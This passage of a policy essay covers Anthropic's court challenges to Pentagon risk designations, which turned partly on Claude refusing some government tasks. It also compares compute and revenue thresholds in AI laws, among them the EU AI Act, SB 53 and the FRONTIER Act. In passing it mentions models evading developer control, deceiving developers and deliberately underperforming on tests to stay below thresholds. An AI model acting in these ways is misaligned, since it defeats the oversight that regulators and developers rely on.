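Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set one aside. The law behind it concerned sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she did not think this described a company openly enforcing its contract terms. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

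On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The law in that case covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority reasoned that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Claude had already declined some tasks from government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that under the ruling a contractor could face the same label for refusing the secretary's demands.

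On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

The dispute gives some support to limits set by suppliers. A restriction trained into a model stays in it, even on a classified network where the company may not be able to monitor its use. But a determined customer can find another supplier or, with an open-weight model, try to train the restriction away. Trump's June memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system or materially alter it without government approval. And limits set by a chatbot supplier don't apply to a guidance program that an engineer can train in an hour.

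It is also fair to object that elected governments have a better claim than a company like Anthropic to decide how their armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, welcomed the ruling because he thinks private firms should not insert their opinions into the chain of command. The objection would be stronger if the government had a clear law on autonomous weapons instead of a policy the Pentagon can rewrite or waive.

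### Checking what the software does

The strongest argument against relying on rules of use is that nobody can verify them. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. Just Security therefore describes the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users reportedly operate semi-autonomously. A software update might be enough to remove the approval step. A foreign inspector could examine the drone to learn its capabilities, but could not tell whether its owner would still require approval in a war.

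Directive 3000.09 requires that engineers be able to reprogram these weapons quickly. This is sensible because they may need to correct a dangerous fault, but an inspector's findings could be out of date the next day. A very large training run is easier to verify, since it occupies a huge building full of chips for weeks. Small guidance programs offer little to inspect during or after training, because the training looks like somebody playing a video game and the finished software fits on a memory card.

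Countries have largely respected the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, even though it has no inspection system. But armies had little to gain from blinding people, and they have a great deal to gain from drones that keep flying when the enemy jams the radio. Without inspections, countries would find it much harder to trust each other to obey a ban on autonomous weapons.

Records of each attack, like those the Senate committee wants, would help a government discipline its own forces. Investigators could see what the sensors detected, which target the software proposed, and whether a person approved it. A rival government would have to trust that the records were complete, but commanders and courts at home could demand the originals. Without such records, disputes like the one over the Kargu-2 in Libya can last for years.

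## Laws that use size to select models and tests to decide

Most laws on the largest AI models use training compute to select which models to examine, then base the response on the results. This approach is sensible, but the American thresholds are too high to cover some of the strongest models, and no general threshold now in force covers specialised biological models.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

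The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law treats training compute as evidence of this, and presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

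The developer can try to rebut the presumption in the same notification. It must show that some specific characteristic makes its model an exception that does not pose a systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the duties stay in place.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the amount of data, the cost and energy of training, test results, and reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a wide reach. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

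The developer of a covered model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can demand further safeguards and ultimately order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also change the compute threshold without a new law, and the Act lists better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so.

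One weakness is that "high-impact" is defined relative to the best models of the day. A model that could help with a cyberattack when it was new is just as able to help a year later, but its developer then has a better case that the rules should no longer cover it, because newer models have overtaken it.

### American thresholds at 10^26 FLOP

American rules have mostly used a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. They also had to report how they protected the resulting weights and how the models did in safety tests, but the order did not give the government power to block a model.

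California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Transformer quotes him asking whether a law should be based on cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which still uses a size threshold but requires much less of the companies above it. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

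New York's RAISE Act originally used training cost to determine which developers it covered. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced that test with a revenue test and brought most of the text close to that of California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission |
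| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | The legislature, after yearly advice from the state's technology department |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Similar to California's, with incidents due within 72 hours | The legislature |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for mainly biological models | None | Report training plans, security measures and test results | The Commerce Department |

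CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and RAISE place duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered auditors and companies that supply computing power. Those suppliers matter for a size threshold because they are among the few outsiders who could check the model size a developer reports.

The American state laws also leave the second stage largely to the companies. In California, developers decide what counts as a dangerous result and how to respond, and the state can fine them for breaking the rules they publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It adds that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their commitments in the past two years.

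### The cost of testing every model

The main argument for a size filter is that testing is expensive. Transformer argues that without a filter, a law would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model. Many startups could not afford these tests, though the largest companies could. Most of the money spent on testing would go to thousands of tests of models that nobody expected to be dangerous.

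Some rough figures show how the burden falls. Suppose a full set of tests costs $1 million, and a developer rents H100 chips for $2 an hour and runs them at 40% of their peak speed:

| Training compute | Cost of the chips | Tests as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $140,000 | About 700% |
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | About 7% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | About 0.7% |

Both prices are assumptions, and the chip costs leave out staff and failed experiments, but other plausible figures would give similar proportions. The same duty could cost a small developer several times as much as its model, while adding little to a large developer's costs.

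The argument assumes that every model would need the full set of tests, but a regulator could ask everyone for a cheap screening test and reserve expensive trials with human participants for models that did well on it. Automated tests can be cheap enough for most startups. AISI's long simulated cyberattack, for example, cost about $46 a run with GLM-5.2. Someone would still have to run the screening test properly on a very large number of models, including the many variants that people make from open weights, so a size filter would remain useful for exempting the smallest.

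In an autumn 2024 article, Transformer expected the threshold to rise over time, so that only a handful of companies would ever have to comply. It left open whether the threshold should eventually fall instead as better algorithms brought dangerous abilities to smaller models, a possibility that has since become the more pressing of the two.

### Other ways to choose

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* sorts possible filters into four groups: properties of the developer, the cost of making the model, the model's measured abilities, and its impact after release. Regulators in other industries use all four. For example, American safety regulators partly exempt firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury records, and the EU places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

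The report suggests choosing the filter that fits the law's purpose, then asking when the number it uses becomes known, how hard that number is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. The last question matters because when an earlier AI law in New York let organisations decide for themselves whether it covered them, there was little sign that they were complying.

The number of staff is a poor filter for selecting companies. The report notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were small by that measure, and that DeepSeek showed how influential a small company's model can be. A huge company in another industry, by contrast, might only be experimenting with AI. Revenue is also a poor filter, since a new company can train a powerful model before it sells anything.

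Spending on AI is more relevant than compute to deciding what a law should cover. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act, a US bill discussed below, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to research and development spending spares smaller innovators. A spending test could also cover everything a company builds. It would have covered the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, whatever the prototype's size, because OpenAI spends billions on AI. However, it would miss a dangerous model built cheaply by a small laboratory.

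General benchmark scores come closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can measure them until the model exists, so they can't help in deciding which training runs need extra security. A developer could also stay below a threshold score by testing its model carelessly or training it to do badly. A general score is also a poor measure of a model with one unusual skill.

Rules based on context of use suit harms that depend on the number or kind of users, such as those from biased hiring software. They are much less suited to accidents inside a company. The Hugging Face attackers had no customers, so a threshold based on the number of users would not have covered them.

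The report concludes that compute works best as an easy-to-apply initial filter and should not be used alone, and that lawmakers should be able to replace compute with another measure as well as adjust the threshold. Of the four laws compared above, the EU's comes closest to this approach, because the Commission can consider several other kinds of evidence when it designates a model.

### What experts agreed on

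Experts gave compute a similar, limited role in the largest survey of expert opinion on these questions. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people in autumn 2024, most of them from a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. The 166 who took part rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

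| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Capability thresholds should indicate when a model needs more safeguards | 1.21 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Compute thresholds should identify models for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
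| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts supported capability thresholds about as strongly as they doubted the tests used to apply them, which sums up the difficulty with the second stage of these laws. They were most divided over whether any threshold should use compute.

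Opinion also differed by employer. People in the private sector were slightly against using compute to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while the other respondents favoured it (0.79). Companies have an interest in how models are selected, but the private-sector group had at most about 25 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Schuett and colleagues warn that the survey's questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. The survey also took place just as OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The experts had not yet seen how much a model might gain from a little extra training, and they might be more doubtful about compute today.

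### Anthropic's lower threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation that would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. The law would cover only developers that also have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research and development budget above $1 billion. A government agency would review these criteria every year, and Anthropic suggests adding a capability threshold if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

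The combination deals with much of the cost argument. Lowering the threshold tenfold covers more models, while the money test exempts most startups. Because a developer can meet that test through either revenue or spending, a well-funded company with no revenue is still covered. But a startup that spent $300 million and trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be exempt even if that model were the best in the world at hacking.

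Covered developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development in fields that could speed up or worsen the other three. An independent evaluator would review the developer's assessment and publish its own. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which strengthens the case for the lower threshold because California's figure misses models at or near the frontier.

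Even with a lower threshold, the framework would require developers to report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it would not have counted as a reportable loss of control, though it might have counted under a separate category for models that deceive their developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. It grew out of a broader draft, which applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The new bill keeps a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and adds two higher tiers based on money.

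Every developer above the compute threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical incidents. A developer that had also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to its records.

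These financial tests require a company to meet both a sales threshold and an AI spending threshold, while Anthropic's requires only one of the two. A company that has spent $5 billion on AI but has not yet sold anything would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

The bill also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though they would have to take into account better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP today and the compute needed falls 3.5-fold a year. In a year it would take about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the threshold, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

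The bill is stricter about incidents than Anthropic's framework is. It counts any loss of control of a covered model as an incident, even if no one is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified if the models involved had been large enough.

Verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh its risk. A model with enormous expected benefits could therefore pass despite a substantial chance of disaster. Verifiers would also have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk.

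In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and said the pieces of the wider package could be combined for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### When the government could block a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and what the developer must do to have it lifted, and the developer could challenge it in court.

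Members of Congress asked for these details after the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. But the bill might not have prevented those restrictions. It would make orders under the bill the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the June order relied on export law and the danger from foreign military intelligence. Orders under the bill would also apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP.

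Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, has a similar test of harm but gives the government a narrower power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to go to a federal judge in Washington to block the model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* adds that no other agency could suspend a model.

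Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from arbitrary orders, a protection Anthropic has particular reason to want, but it also slows orders and limits their reach. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents the leading laboratories recently disclosed caused neither damage above $1 billion nor widespread deaths.

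A test of imminent harm also works poorly for some dangers. The FRONTIER Act counts only harm from a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues expected most of the harm from public access to a model like Mythos Preview to come from phishing and other common crimes. Thousands of separate frauds might never legally count as one catastrophe. The test may also come too late to stop a biological attack that is prepared slowly, because by the time the danger is clearly imminent, the attacker may no longer need the model.

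Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to have milder powers that it can use earlier, such as requiring a company to fix a gap in its safeguards. This would make the second stage more useful, because most test results will be worrying rather than catastrophic.

### Amodei's November outline

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes acting earlier than either bill. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles, which would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, before their staff use it, and before releasing it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the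 risk was unacceptable. Evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's. Models above a given level of ability would have to meet safety standards set for that level.

Under the remaining principle, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, so that researchers had time to study the new model first. The responsible agency could extend the wait.

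The wait would slow a fast developer more than a slow one. If a company produces a much better model every 180 days, a 90-day wait lets each model help with its successor for only half the time. If progress speeds up and the interval falls to 90 days, the newest model can't help with its immediate successor at all. The rule doesn't depend on compute, so it would keep working if most of the improvement came from better algorithms. But somebody would have to decide what counts as "much more capable", and developers would have a reason to improve their models in many small steps.

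Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. During those two weeks, staff can use a new model for safety and security research but not to make the next model more capable. The company has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

Mowshowitz supports the outline but doubts that it would force a reluctant company to behave well. He asks who would audit the risk assessments, and thinks a company could easily write one that met the letter of the law. He also says that developers have not given resident evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. Common Dreams reports a more basic objection from Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable.

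Amodei's essay also says that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and the FRONTIER Act would do much the same. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its present threshold, California and New York could not lower their own thresholds to cover models that the Act leaves out.

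### Three models under each rule

Three hypothetical models show how much the choice of filter matters. The first is a large but weak general-purpose model, trained badly with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The second is smaller, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but is among the best in the world at hacking. The first two models come from different companies, each of which earns $10 billion a year and spends the same amount on AI. The third is a biological model that a non-profit laboratory trained on DNA with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much compute as Evo 2 used.

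| Rule | Large, weak model | Smaller, strong model | Biological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Selected, but the developer can try to rebut | Selected | Missed |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Selected | Missed | Missed |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | Selected | Missed | Selected |
| FRONTIER Act | Selected | Missed | Missed |
| Anthropic's June framework | Selected | Selected | Missed |
| Amodei's outline | Probably missed | Selected | Probably missed |
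| Spending alone, above $1 billion a year | Selected | Selected | Missed |
| General benchmark score | Missed | Selected | No score |

Selecting the weak model does little harm. Its developer pays for tests that show the model is weak, and these are a small part of the budget for a model this large. A cap at 10^26 FLOP would instead have forbidden the model, although it was less dangerous than the one the cap allowed.

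The most serious failure of the present American thresholds is that they don't cover the strong model. They could cover it later, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add the compute from further training to the original total. If the developer used another 6 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10^26. But the model was already dangerous before that. If a startup had trained it, Anthropic's framework would not have covered it either, though the EU's threshold would have, because it has no financial test.

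The biological model is not covered because it is both too small and too specialized, and lowering the general threshold would fix only the first problem. The FRONTIER Act covers models that train on broad data and can do a wide range of tasks, so a DNA model would probably remain outside it even with a thousand times as much compute. The EU's power to designate smaller models applies only to general-purpose models, and the Commission's guidelines focus mainly on those that produce text, speech, images or video. Biden's order did cover the biological model, but it would also have covered a harmless protein model of the same size, and it only required the developer to report. Officials would have needed tests made for biology to decide what should happen next.
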